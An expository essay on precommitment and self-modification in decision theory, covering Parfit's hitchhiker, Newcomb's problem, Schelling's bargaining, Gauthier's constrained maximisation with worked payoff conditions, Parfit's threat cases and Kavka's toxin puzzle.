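# Changing Yourself Before You Are Predicted: Self-Modification and Emotions as Partial Commitments

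## What does it mean to commit yourself before someone predicts you?

In decision theory and game theory, a commitment is anything that makes a later act more certain than the agent's later interests alone would make it. A signed contract is a commitment, and so is a bad temper that everyone in the office knows about. Commitments are useful because other people act on forecasts. A lender or a rival decides what to do today by guessing what the agent will do next month, and an agent who can make the right act more certain gets better treatment today. The difficulty is that the act itself often costs more than it brings when the time comes. An agent may then gain from self-modification, which means deliberately changing its own dispositions, preferences or decision procedure, provided the change comes before the forecast. (A disposition is a standing tendency to act in a certain way when a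 certain situation arises.)

### The hitchhiker in the desert

The best-known example comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A traveller's car breaks down in a desert at midnight, and the only other driver who comes past is a stranger. The traveller cannot pay on the spot, so he promises a large reward when they reach his home. But he never does what he believes will be worse for himself, and he cannot lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He knows that once he is home, paying will only cost him money, so he knows that he will not pay. The driver can tell, and leaves him to spend the night in the desert. If the traveller were someone who keeps promises even at a loss, he would have got home and lost only the reward.

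Parfit argues that the man cannot decide, while still in the desert, to pay later, even though that decision would get him home. In Parfit's words, "I cannot decide to do what I know that I shall not do". Only someone who expects to pay can decide to pay, and this man rightly expects that he won't.

In a later retelling, *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, the traveller is about to die of thirst, the driver is an expert on facial expressions, and the lift costs $1,000, to be withdrawn from a cash machine in town. The driver is as selfish as the traveller and does not want the bother of going to a small claims court. Even if he is only fairly good at reading faces, a traveller who would pay has a better chance of a lift than one who would not, and that improvement may easily be worth more than $1,000 to a dying man. Decision theorists call the driver a predictor, a term that in this literature covers anyone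 who acts on a forecast of what the agent will do, whether the forecast is perfect or only better than chance.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the other standard case, and Nozick (1969) presented it to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. A being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices has set out two boxes. The clear box holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the being predicted that the player would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the player would take both. The being has already made its prediction and filled the boxes when the player chooses whether to take the opaque box alone or both.

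| | The being predicted "opaque box only" | The being predicted "both boxes" |
|---|---|---|
| Player takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Player takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. The player cannot now change what is in the boxes. Let *p* be the player's probability that the million is there. Taking only the opaque box is worth 1,000,000*p* dollars, and taking both is worth 1,000,000*p* + 1,000. The second figure is larger whatever *p* is, so a causal decision theorist takes both boxes. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* supports this with an example in which a friend has seen inside the opaque box and can signal which choice would pay better. The friend will signal "both" whether the box is empty or full, so the player can take both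 without waiting for the signal.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news, given everything correlated with it. Suppose the player is 95% confident that the being has predicted correctly. The news that one will take only the opaque box is then worth 0.95 × $1,000,000, or $950,000, while the news that one will take both is worth 0.05 × $1,001,000 plus 0.95 × $1,000, or $51,000. An evidential decision theorist therefore takes one box, and with these payoffs would do so for any predictor accuracy above 50.05%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* contrasts the causal and evidential standards as efficacy and auspiciousness. Usually the same act meets both standards, but in Newcomb's problem the efficacious act is taking both boxes and the auspicious act is taking one.

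Philosophers have argued about the right choice for more than fifty years. People who favour one box point out that players who take one box nearly always leave with a million. People who favour two reply that those players were lucky the being had put a million in the box, and that each could have had $1,000 more by taking both. The textbook compares the one-box players to business-class passengers, who are richer than passengers in economy, though buying a business-class ticket will not make anyone rich.

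Switching from CDT to EDT does not save the hitchhiker, however. Once he is in town, he already knows he has survived, so paying the driver would give him no further evidence of it. An evidential decision theorist therefore keeps the $1,000, just as a causal one does, and the driver, predicting this, leaves either one to die in the desert.

### How a bargainer gains by losing freedom

The economist Thomas Schelling had earlier studied the same subject through bargaining. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) states the idea as a paradox: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalls thinking of it as a graduate student and then seeing it at work for five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations.

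Schelling's main illustration is the sale of a house that is worth $20,000 to the buyer, who wants to pay $16,000. If the seller knows what the house is worth to the buyer, it doesn't help the buyer to say falsely that he won't pay more than $16,000. Schelling advises him to make the claim true by placing an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would then cost him more than $21,000 in total. Once he shows the seller the bet, the seller can only take $16,000 or keep the house, so the buyer benefits from having made some of his own options worse.

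This works only if the seller can see the bet and cannot easily undo it. Schelling notes that the seller might offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, which would restart the haggling with the third party included. A commitment like this makes giving way expensive but not impossible. Dutta (2024) builds a formal bargaining model on this idea, in which players can commit because concessions are costly, and how far a player can commit depends on what that player demands.

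Threats and promises have the same structure as the bet. Someone who threatens an act that would hurt both sides, such as ramming a car that does not give way, has no reason to carry out the threat either before or after the event. He may still have a good reason to bind himself to carry it out, because a threat that works never has to be carried out. For promises, Schelling's example is the corporation's legal "right" to be sued. During a lawsuit it looks like a pure liability, but without it nobody would have lent the corporation money. In the retelling, the driver will not bother with a court, so the hitchhiker cannot offer such a right and has only his character to back his promise.

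### Devices, dispositions and preferences

An agent can give up freedom by changing the world around it, its own tendencies, or what it wants. Researchers sometimes treat these together, but they raise different problems.

An outside device changes the agent's options or incentives without changing the agent. Examples include the house buyer's bet, contracts, and an army burning the bridge behind it. A traveller who could leave a gold watch with the driver as security would not need to change his character, because he would pay to get the watch back.

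An agent that changes its disposition comes to act in a certain way even when another act would serve it better. The trustworthy traveller would still rather keep the $1,000, but he hands it over anyway. Parfit thinks people can deliberately bring about many such changes by forming habits, changing jobs, moving house, reading certain books or having children, and they can often foresee roughly how this will affect their motives. Schelling notes that a man making a threat that would hurt him to carry out may pretend to want revenge so badly that he does not mind the harm to himself, though Schelling suspects that this option is open mainly to people who really are vengeful.

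Changing a preference goes deeper than changing a disposition, because the agent no longer sees the act as a loss. If the traveller comes to care more about keeping his word than about $1,000, he pays because he most wants to, and he can do so while still following orthodox causal decision theory. Parfit groups desires and dispositions together as "motives" to save words, but the difference matters here because an agent who has changed only its disposition still acts against its preferences when it pays.

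An agent that changes its preferences to win a bargain may find that it no longer wants what it was bargaining for. The house sale illustrates this risk. The buyer claims the house is worth only $16,000 to him, but it is worth more because it is near his business. He could make the claim true by moving the business elsewhere. The seller would then believe him and might well sell at that price. But the buyer would have paid $16,000 for a house worth $16,000 to him, and Schelling remarks that he is no better off than if he had paid the higher price.

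### Why the order of events matters

Suppose a player learns on Monday that the being will examine her on Tuesday and offer her the boxes on Wednesday. On Monday she can bind herself to take only the opaque box. Binding means fixing a later act so that no decision remains when the time comes. Schwarz describes this in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* as turning her future self into an automaton that carries out the plan. Schwarz thinks it uncontroversial that she should do this if she can.

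If the being is right 99% of the time, a player who has bound herself to take one box can expect $990,000, while a player who will take both can expect $11,000. On Monday, these figures give both causal and evidential decision theorists a reason to commit, because what the player does on Monday affects what the being finds on Tuesday. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) accordingly argue in *Functional Decision Theory* that a CDT agent would eagerly accept a binding precommitment that takes effect before the prediction. If the same contract is offered on Wednesday morning, a causal decision theorist will refuse it, because it would cost her $1,000 and could not change what is in the opaque box.

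Committing early helps only if the commitment can affect the outcome, though. Yudkowsky and Soares compare Newcomb's problem with an imaginary world in which smoking is harmless, but an arterial lesion causes people both to love smoking and to develop cancer. In both problems, a tempting act is correlated with a bad outcome. Yet a CDT agent would reject a contract that bound her never to smoke, even one that took effect before the cancer spread, because it would do nothing to the lesion. In Newcomb's problem, an early commitment can improve her prospects because the predictor examines her and responds to what she is going to do.

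Schelling makes the same distinction for people who receive threats. A man too obstinate to heed a threat may deter others from making it, but only if they can see his obstinacy before they commit themselves. Being stubborn or out of town when the threat arrives doesn't help him, because the other side is already committed. Similarly, the hitchhiker has to be honest by the time the driver looks at his face. If he becomes honest only on the road home, he gains nothing from the change, and the driver gets $1,000.

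In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the player learns about the prediction only after the predictor has scanned her brain. By then it is too late to commit herself, so the players who do well are those who already happened to have the right disposition. While teaching the problem to undergraduates, Schwarz noticed that few of the students who favoured one box were reasoning from evidential decision theory (EDT). They argued that committing to one box would make the million likely. After some discussion, many of them agreed that this reasoning also supports taking one box when *both* boxes are transparent, a case in which EDT favours taking two. The students had a good argument for committing before the scan, but it is much less obvious that they had an argument about what to do once the boxes are in front of them.

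### Acquiring a disposition, acting on it, and being able to

Discussions of these cases often fail to separate three questions: whether an agent should acquire a disposition, whether it is rational to act on it when the time comes, and whether the agent can do either.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal decision theorists may hold that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, but not to take one box. A player who arrives without that disposition and takes both boxes chooses correctly given her situation, though she made a mistake earlier by not preparing. Similarly, Parfit argues that a purely self-interested person has every reason to become trustworthy, yet acts irrationally by the standard of self-interest each time he keeps a promise that leaves him worse off. Schwarz avoids this conflict by arguing that an agent that has truly bound itself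 makes no decision at the boxes, so there is no decision to call irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares reject the split between rational dispositions and rational acts. They hold that a rational agent doesn't need to bind itself because it can adopt the best predisposition on the spot, an idea close to what others call policy selection (choosing the best overall rule and then following it).

Parfit's self-interested people should change their dispositions "if they can", meaning if the change is causally possible given human nature and the particular person. The traveller may see that he ought to be trustworthy but be unable to become so in the few minutes before the driver loses patience. Even if he manages it, he might still lose his resolve to pay when he reaches the cash machine.

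Human commitments are usually partial. They hold only up to some level of temptation or only with some probability, or other people can't see them clearly. Schelling found most ways of committing oneself ambiguous, unsure or only occasionally available. *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (Schelling, 1982) adds that making a later decision irreversible in advance can be difficult or impossible. Parfit thought people were only partly transparent. If so, a promise that falls short of a guarantee can still persuade a driver to give someone a lift, and anger and guilt may serve some of the functions of a contract.

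## When does it pay to change your own disposition?

An agent can treat changing its disposition as an ordinary investment. It gives up something now, and perhaps something else later, so that others who assess its disposition in the meantime will treat it better. The benefit depends on how accurately they can assess it and how they respond.

### The price of binding in Newcomb's problem

Suppose a player can bind herself before the being scans her, and that the being predicts either kind of player correctly with probability *p*. If she binds herself to take one box, she gets the million whenever the being is right, so she can expect 1,000,000*p* dollars. If she remains disposed to take both, she always gets the $1,000 and gets the million only when the being is wrong, so she can expect 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − *p*). Subtracting the second figure from the first gives the value of binding:

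(2*p* − 1) × $1,000,000 − $1,000

This is positive when *p* is above 0.5005, the same accuracy at which evidential decision theory starts to favour taking one box.

The threshold is very low because the million is so much larger than the thousand. If the being is right only 60% of the time, the bound player can expect $600,000 and the unbound player $401,000, so binding is worth up to $199,000. At 51% accuracy it is still worth $19,000. These figures assume that the player is sure to face the problem. A player who sees a 1% chance of ever meeting the 60% being should pay no more than $1,990 to be bound.

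An accurate being, in this case, is one that can tell one-boxers from two-boxers. If nine players in ten take one box, a being that always predicts "one box" will be right 90% of the time, but it will also put the million in the box for everyone, and a player who binds herself to one-boxing will lose $1,000. With these payoffs, binding herself pays only if the million is more than a tenth of a percentage point likelier for a one-boxer than for a two-boxer.

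The hitchhiker's calculation is slightly different because he pays only if he gets the lift. Suppose the driver picks up 60% of travellers who would pay and 40% of those who would not. Becoming someone who pays raises his chance of rescue by 20 percentage points, at an expected cost of $600 (a 60% chance of paying $1,000). The change is worth making if he values rescue at more than $3,000.

### Predictors who reward the other disposition

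The examples so far have involved only a predictor that rewards one-boxers. Some philosophers suggest that everyone should bind themselves to one-boxing now, in case they meet such a predictor. Schwarz objects that this advice overlooks other possible predictors, and illustrates his objection with a case called Newcomb's Revenge.

In Newcomb's Revenge, the player has the same boxes and options as in the original Newcomb's problem, but a demon has tried to detect what she *would do in the original*. It left the opaque box empty if it concluded that she would take one box there, and put in a million dollars if it concluded that she would take both. Everyone should take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, including people who would take one in the original. But if the demon is always right, those who would take one box in the original leave with $1,000, while those who would take both leave with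 $1,001,000.

A commenter on Schwarz's post asked whether an agent could bind itself to take one box in the original problem and two in the Revenge. Schwarz answered that it could, but that this would not help, because the demon pays according to the agent's disposition in the original problem. Adopting a different rule for the Revenge does not change that disposition.

The best disposition therefore depends on which predictors the agent expects to meet. If the predictor is 60% accurate in both cases, a one-boxing disposition gains $199,000 in the original problem and loses $200,000 in the Revenge. An agent who will face one or the other should become a one-boxer only if the probability of facing the original is at least just over 50.1%. The forum post *Functional Decision Theory vs Causal Decision Theory* likewise points out that it is easy to invent problems that punish agents for following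 functional decision theory, Yudkowsky and Soares's proposal, and spare those who follow CDT. Schwarz sees no difference in fairness between a demon that favours two-boxers and one that favours one-boxers, though defenders of functional decision theory might call cases that punish its followers unfair.

Schwarz also thinks the Revenge is no more far-fetched than the original, but this is the weaker part of the argument. Another commenter replied that people constantly judge character to decide whom to trust, while vengeful demons are rare. That seems right for human life. A lender has an obvious reason to favour borrowers who will repay, and it is hard to think why anyone would pay people for being untrustworthy. Being trustworthy does carry a more ordinary risk, though, because a swindler also judges character and looks for people who will keep their side of a bargain while he breaks his.

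### Agents who read each other imperfectly

The philosopher David Gauthier included such swindlers in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), where he asks whether people benefit from becoming cooperative. Two people play a prisoner's dilemma once. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. A straightforward maximiser always chooses the act with the highest expected payoff at the time, so he defects. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people who share her disposition and defects against everyone else.

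If nobody could read anyone's disposition, straightforward maximisers would do better than constrained ones, because they could exploit them. Constrained maximisers would do better if people were transparent, meaning that others could read their dispositions perfectly. They would then cooperate only with one another, and nobody would cooperate with a straightforward maximiser. Gauthier thought real people were translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions "not with certainty, but as more than mere guesswork". Greene (2013) argues in *Rationality and Success* that transparency is best understood as being reliably predictable, which makes cases like the hitchhiker's a version of Newcomb's problem in which someone has already opened the million-dollar box.

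*Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained* (Esmaeili, 2021) goes through Gauthier's calculation for translucent people. The payoff is 1 for exploiting someone, *u″* for mutual cooperation, *u′* for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited, with 1 > *u″* > *u′* > 0. The letter *p* now stands for the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate. When a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward one, *q* is the chance that she fails to recognise him while he recognises her, so that he exploits her. Constrained maximisers make up a share *r* of the population.

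Both kinds of person get *u′* unless something better or worse happens. With probability *rp*, a constrained maximiser meets a fellow and they cooperate, which adds *u″* − *u′*. With probability (1 − *r*)*q*, she meets someone who exploits her, and she loses *u′*. Her expected payoff is

*u′* + *rp*(*u″* − *u′*) − (1 − *r*)*qu′*

A straightforward maximiser does better than *u′* only when he meets a constrained maximiser and exploits her, which happens with probability *rq* and adds 1 − *u′*. His expected payoff is

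*u′* + *rq*(1 − *u′*)

Constrained maximising pays when the first expression is larger. Cancelling *u′* and dividing through by *rq*(*u″* − *u′*) gives Gauthier's condition:

*p*/*q* > (1 − *u′*)/(*u″* − *u′*) + (1 − *r*)*u′*/[*r*(*u″* − *u′*)]

The first term on the right compares the gain from exploiting someone with the gain from cooperating. It is always greater than 1, so successful cooperation has to be more likely than exploitation even if almost everyone is a constrained maximiser. The second term accounts for constrained maximisers' losses to exploiters, and it grows as constrained maximisers become rarer.

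If *u′* = 1/3, *u″* = 2/3 and *r* = 1/2, the first term is 2 and the second is 1, so *p* must be more than three times *q*. When *p* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.2, constrained and straightforward maximisers can both expect exactly 0.4. If *p* rises to 0.8, the constrained maximiser can expect about 0.43, while the straightforward maximiser can still expect 0.4. With the same payoffs, the required ratio changes with the population as follows.

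| Share of constrained maximisers (*r*) | *p*/*q* must exceed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11 |
| 25% | 5 |
| 50% | 3 |
| 90% | 2.1 |

A smaller gain from cooperation also makes the condition harder to meet. If *u″* is 1/2 instead of 2/3, the gain is half as large and the required ratio at *r* = 1/2 doubles to 6.

Reaching these ratios requires much better character-reading than Newcomb's problem does. Suppose everyone reads everyone else correctly with the same probability *t*, independently. Then *p* is *t*², *q* is *t*(1 − *t*), and *p*/*q* is *t*/(1 − *t*). The ratio exceeds 3 only if people read each other correctly more than 75% of the time. At 60% the ratio is only 1.5, too low for these payoffs in any population. The same 60% accuracy made binding worth $199,000 in Newcomb's problem, where the prize is a thousand times the sacrifice and nobody profits from the player's mistakes.

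An agent can benefit from getting better at reading others as well as from changing itself. Gauthier stresses that people who neglect this skill will miss the benefits of constraint and may wrongly conclude that it has none. Parfit (2001) remarks that appearing trustworthy while remaining ready to break promises would be better still, but Gauthier replied that people are too translucent to keep up the pretence.

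### What other people are doing meanwhile

Gauthier's condition treats *r* as fixed, but the other people may be reconsidering their dispositions too. Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, finds this inconsistent, because Gauthier has people respond to one another's expected choices when they decide whether to cooperate, but take everyone else's character as given when they choose their own. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, fixes a smaller gap in the calculation by allowing for the chance that one constrained maximiser mistakes another for an exploiter and defects against her by accident. Franssen argues that even with this fix, the result holds only for a single chooser who joins a population that follows fixed rules. This is a serious limit on Gauthier's larger aim of showing that rational people in general would become cooperative, but it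 matters less to one person deciding how to live among neighbours whose characters are already formed.

The comparison also covers only two dispositions, but there are many ways of being cooperative. Gauthier recommended cooperating only on roughly fair terms, since people who accept any deal better than nothing will attract greedy partners. *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice* (Koons 1994) builds on work by Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman to show that this advice can fail. In a society where most people insist on fairness, one person who relaxes her standards can deal with the few greedy people as well as the fair ones. Her change does almost nothing to encourage greed, so she still benefits from her neighbours' firmness without giving up the deals they refuse.

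Koons's remedy is a stricter disposition to insist on a fair share and refuse to deal with anyone who lacks this same disposition. In Koons's three-person game, nobody gains by abandoning the stricter disposition once all three have it. But the game has other stable outcomes, in which two people are greedy and the third puts up with them. A person benefits from adopting the stricter disposition only if enough others adopt it too.

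Mintoff raises another difficulty, which applies even to two transparent constrained maximisers. If each will cooperate only if she expects the other to, both may wait even though they recognise each other perfectly. Mintoff discusses Richmond Campbell's solution, which is to make cooperation depend on some other trait, such as being ready to return a favour when moving second. Without something like this, *p* could be low however well people read each other.

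### Costs that the formulas leave out

The sums above give the most a change could be worth, because they leave out what an agent loses by making the change and living with it afterwards.

Lost flexibility is hard to avoid. MacIntosh (1991), in *Preference's Progress*, points out that once others have decided how to treat the agent, the agent would do better to drop its cooperative disposition. If others foresee that, they will not cooperate, so the disposition has to be durable to secure their cooperation. (MacIntosh thinks acting on it is then not rational, but that is a separate question.) But a durable disposition also persists when circumstances change. A player who has bound herself to take one box *whatever happens* will leave the clear box behind even if somebody has put $2,000,000 in it.

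The change may also go wrong. Koons notes that Gauthier's argument depends on people being able to alter how they make decisions. If an attempt to become a one-boxer works only half the time and otherwise leaves the player unchanged, its value against the 60% being falls from $199,000 to $99,500, before counting the effort. The change could also work too well. A traveller who trains himself to keep every promise may keep even those a swindler tricked him into making. Even after a successful change, the agent may be misread. The 60% being mistakes four in ten bound players for two-boxers, and those players get nothing.

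An agent cannot tailor her disposition to a situation she does not foresee. A player who knows she will face Newcomb's problem can bind herself for that one occasion, and she need not worry about Newcomb's Revenge unless she also expects that demon. The hitchhiker has no such warning, so only a standing disposition acquired before he knew about the desert, the driver or the price of the lift could have helped him. A disposition broad enough to cover a rescue he had not imagined will also cover bargains he would have wanted to refuse.

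## If it was rational to acquire a disposition, is it rational to act on it?

Suppose the hitchhiker did become a man who keeps his promises. The driver saw this in his face and took him to town, where the hitchhiker is now standing at the cash machine. Paying will cost him $1,000 and bring him nothing. Gauthier and Parfit agree that it was rational for him to become trustworthy. Gauthier thinks it follows that it is rational for him to pay. Parfit thinks paying is irrational, even though the hitchhiker had good reason to become someone who would do it.

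### Gauthier's argument

In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier objects to the ordinary theory, on which an act is rational if it is the best thing to do from that moment on. He illustrates the objection with a story adapted from Hume. A farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's the week after. Both would do better if they helped each other with the harvest. But the farmer is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so his reputation no longer matters to him, and he has no particular feeling for his neighbour. Once his own crops are in, he will gain nothing by helping with hers. She is a good judge of sincerity and knows all this, so she doesn't help him, and each harvests alone.

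Gauthier rejects the reply that the farmer has done as well as a rational man in his position can. He argues that a lack of strength or charm limits what a person can do, but rationality is only a way of choosing among the things he can do. If a person correctly follows what he takes to be his reasons and can still expect to do worse by his own aims than he might have, Gauthier concludes that he is wrong about what his reasons are.

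Gauthier therefore assesses ways of deliberating before he assesses acts. A way of deliberating is rational if using it makes the agent's life go as well as possible, counting both the acts it leads to and the acts it makes possible, such as giving a sincere assurance. An act is rational if a rational way of deliberating supports it. The farmer would do best to assure his neighbour sincerely and then leave for Florida without helping her. He cannot plan to do both, because he can give a sincere assurance only if he intends to help. The best plan open to him is to promise help and then give it.

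Gauthier imagines an objector, who may be Parfit, replying that the farmer should merely *convince* himself that helping is rational. Beliefs seem to offer a parallel, since a false belief can be useful and still be false. Gauthier rejects the parallel because, although truth is a standard for beliefs that does not depend on how anyone reasons, he denies that single acts have a comparable standard of their own. Much of his disagreement with Parfit depends on this denial.

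### A threat over a coconut

Parfit, in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, uses threats to test Gauthier's view, because loyalty to a disposition is less appealing with threats than with promises. Two people on a desert island can read each other perfectly. One becomes a threat-fulfiller, disposed to carry out his threats whatever the consequences, and plans to enslave the other by threatening to set off a bomb. The other can keep his freedom only by becoming a threat-ignorer, disposed to disregard threats whatever the consequences. This should work, since there is no point in threatening someone who will ignore the threat. But in a momentary lapse, the threat-fulfiller sincerely threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut.

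Parfit distinguishes three versions of Gauthier's view, and asks what each implies about the coconut.

| Version | It is rational to act on a disposition if ... |
|---|---|
| (A) | the agent acquired it because he reasonably believed that this would make his life go better |
| (B) | the agent now has reason to believe that acquiring it made his life go better |
| (C) | the agent has reason to believe that having it is making his life go better now |

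Under (A), the threat-ignorer should keep the coconut and die, because he had excellent reasons for becoming a threat-ignorer. Gauthier at first accepted this, and responded to the example in *Morals by Agreement* with "We are unmoved". He later moved to (B), which lets an agent abandon a disposition once it has plainly failed. The threat-ignorer is about to die because of his disposition, so he no longer has reason to think it made his life go better, and he can hand over the coconut.

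Parfit then changes the story. Suppose the disposition has already saved the man's life, perhaps by stopping him from obeying an order that would have killed him. Acquiring it was then good for him on balance, even if it kills him today, and (B) implies that he should let it kill him. Parfit can see the appeal of keeping a promise out of loyalty to a disposition one has gained from, but he sees no sense in dying over a coconut because ignoring threats was once a good idea. To rule out the thought that death might be better than slavery, he adds that a rescue party has just landed on the beach. Gauthier would have to agree that the man should now try to lose his disposition, and if it is irrational to keep it, it is hard to see why acting on it must still be rational.

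Version (C) gives the sensible answer in all these cases, because a disposition that is about to kill someone is not making his life go better. But if Gauthier accepts (C), he must give up the conclusion he most wanted, that it is rational to keep promises even at a loss. Trustworthiness helps people while they are negotiating agreements, but when the time comes to keep one, they are often not negotiating another. If someone could break a promise quickly and in secret, it would be better for her to lose her trustworthiness for just long enough to break it, and (C) then implies that breaking it is rational. The traveller at the cash machine is in this position, because the honesty that got him out of the desert is now about to cost him $1,000.

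Gauthier could reply that the threat-ignorer might have chosen a more careful disposition, to ignore threats except when doing so would be disastrous. But Gauthier himself observes that any such exception could make the disposition less useful beforehand, since a threatener who knew of it would only have to threaten something disastrous. Parfit also argues that if Gauthier allowed exceptions for threats, he would have to allow them for promises.

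Alternatively, Gauthier might say that a truly trustworthy person is unable to break her promise, so she cannot be irrational for keeping it. By the same reasoning, a threat-ignorer who could not bring himself to give up the coconut, with rescuers already on the beach, would be rational to die. His inability might excuse him from some kinds of criticism, but it would not make his act rational.

### The man who takes a drug

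Parfit's other main example, Schelling's Case, is a problem even for (C). A robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless the man unlocks his safe. Giving in would also be risky, since the robber might kill the whole family to avoid being caught. The man has a drug that will make him temporarily insane, and he takes it. The robber can now see that threats are useless, and a madman won't call the police, so the robber has less reason to kill anyone. Both philosophers think taking the drug is rational.

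Before the robber leaves, the man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier replied that these acts are rational in the ordinary way, since they help convince the robber that the man is beyond persuasion. In response, Parfit adds that the robber watched him swallow the drug and already knows what it does, so the beatings and burnings achieve nothing. It is still best for the man to be mad while the robber is in the house, so (C) implies that whatever he does out of madness is rational, unless it does so much harm that it outweighs the benefit of being mad. Parfit points out that even Hume required a rational agent to be *trying* to achieve his aims, and this man is trying to frustrate his own.

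This seems to be a decisive objection to (C). A disposition can be useful because of how others respond to it, even if the acts it produces are useless or harmful. The example is a weaker objection to the account in *Assure and Threaten*, where an agent's reasons come partly from intentions he has formed. The farmer who promises help has formed an intention to help, but the robbery victim only formed an intention to take a drug and never planned to burn his manuscripts.

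### When a theory recommends its rival

In an early version of his argument, Gauthier began by accepting the ordinary view that an act is rational if the agent can expect it to be best for him. He then argued that people would do better if they believed Gauthier's view, so it would be rational, on the ordinary view, to adopt his. He concluded that his own view was correct.

Shelly Kagan pointed out in a letter to Parfit that this argument gives Gauthier's view no support. If the ordinary view is true, Gauthier's must be false, because the two are incompatible. If the ordinary view is false, it doesn't matter what that view implies people should believe.

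Gauthier later dropped the first step and argued directly that accepting his view is better for people. Parfit thinks this argument still confuses a useful belief with a true one. Gauthier had imagined a demon who rewards certain beliefs about rationality, and had agreed that those beliefs would be false however large the reward. Parfit supposes that the demon rewards the belief that nobody acts rationally unless he is called Bertie and is wearing a pink bow tie. If Gauthier can show only that his view is useful, Parfit concludes, the rationality of keeping promises to our own disadvantage may be only "a useful illusion".

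Believers in the ordinary view would not obviously do worse. They too have reason to make themselves trustworthy, since doing so is itself the act with the best expected results. Gauthier can reply that this change is harder for them. Someone who thinks it irrational to retaliate after an attack may need drugs or hypnosis to become a person who would, while someone who thinks it rational may be able to become one just by deciding to. Parfit accepts that this could be true, but he doubts that people can easily talk themselves into a belief just because it would be useful.

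The philosopher David Lewis had made a related point about nuclear deterrence. He agreed that it could be rational to *intend* to retaliate, because the intention might prevent an attack, but denied that it would be rational to retaliate if the attack came. Gauthier answered that nobody can consistently accept a policy and reject the acts it requires. Parfit replies that deterrence requires only the intention. He argues that if retaliating were also needed for the policy to succeed, and the policy was good for the agent, then retaliating could not be bad for the agent. He compares acts like retaliation to the regrettable side-effects of a justified policy, which one can accept without thinking any better of them.

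### When the other side has already moved

As MacIntosh pointed out, a cooperative disposition stops being useful once the other person has acted. This creates a dilemma for Gauthier, because the test that favoured adopting the disposition now favours dropping it. If the agent can drop it, she should do so and then defect. If she cannot, others can rely on her, but then the disposition causes her to cooperate without giving her a reason to, and she is hardly choosing at all.

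Gauthier might say that the disposition that counts is the one that is best overall. MacIntosh answers that "overall" can only mean from now on, and that the best disposition from now on changes once the other person has acted. MacIntosh admits that it would be odd to blame someone for keeping a disposition she cannot lose, but Gauthier's test still seems to require her to lose it. MacIntosh's own solution is for her to change what she wants, so that she cooperates because she prefers to.

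Mintoff replies that the dilemma overlooks the nature of intention. He draws on an account of rational intention that philosophers were increasingly accepting for independent reasons, and argues that it allows an agent to hold herself to a course both rationally and voluntarily. On such accounts, forming an intention settles a question, and a reasonable person does not reopen it every time she might gain by doing so. She could reconsider, but if she has learned nothing that calls for it, she can rationally and freely do what she decided to do.

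Whether this works depends on what should count as new information. MacIntosh thinks the other person's move changes the situation, because the disposition can no longer do its owner any good. But the owner expected this change. The farmer knew when he gave his word that his neighbour would help first, and that he would then have nothing to gain by helping her. If foreseen changes were enough to justify reconsidering a decision, an intention of this sort could never last until it was needed. That shows why such intentions would be useful, though Parfit would say it does not show that it is rational to carry them out.

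### The toxin puzzle

Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, describes a case in which an agent gets paid for an intention alone. An eccentric billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. If you have that intention at midnight, the money will be in your bank account hours before you are due to drink, and you are free to change your mind and not drink it.

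This looks like easy money, but by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the million or not, and drinking will only make you ill. You know this tonight, so you expect not to drink, and it seems you cannot intend to do something you expect not to do. Kavka concludes that a rational person could not form the intention. The million gives her a reason to intend to drink but no reason to drink, and her intentions follow her reasons for acting. The hitchhiker had the same trouble in the desert, where he could not decide to pay because he knew he wouldn't.

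Gauthier thinks that a rational person would form the intention to drink the toxin and then drink it. He asks the reader to imagine being tied to a couch overnight with a tube in their mouth and a timer set to release the toxin in the morning. If the billionaire would accept this as proof of intention, $1,000,000 would be worth a night of misery and a day of illness. Deciding to drink is better still, since it avoids the night on the couch. Gauthier thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin".

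The couch example does not really help Gauthier, because a person strapped to the couch makes no choice in the morning. Kavka's supporters can agree that it was worth being strapped in. Gauthier expects this answer and returns to his original complaint that, on the ordinary view, a rational person has to get around her own rationality to get the money.

Gauthier argues that an agent should keep a commitment if she expects to end up better off by keeping it than if she had never made it. Someone who drinks the toxin ends up with a million dollars and a day's illness, which is better than having neither, so by this rule she should drink. The hitchhiker should also pay, since he is better off at home without the $1,000 than still in the desert with it.

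The philosopher Michael Bratman disagrees with Gauthier about the toxin. In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1999), he tries to explain when people should stick to their plans, and rejects two simpler views. On the first, called sophistication, people should go by how they rank their options when they act. The main objection, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, is that anyone who does this will give in to temptation. On the second, called resolution, people should go by how they ranked their options when they made the plan. Bratman finds this too restrictive, according to Alberts in *Bratman on Intending*, because it leaves people unable to respond when they come to see their options differently.

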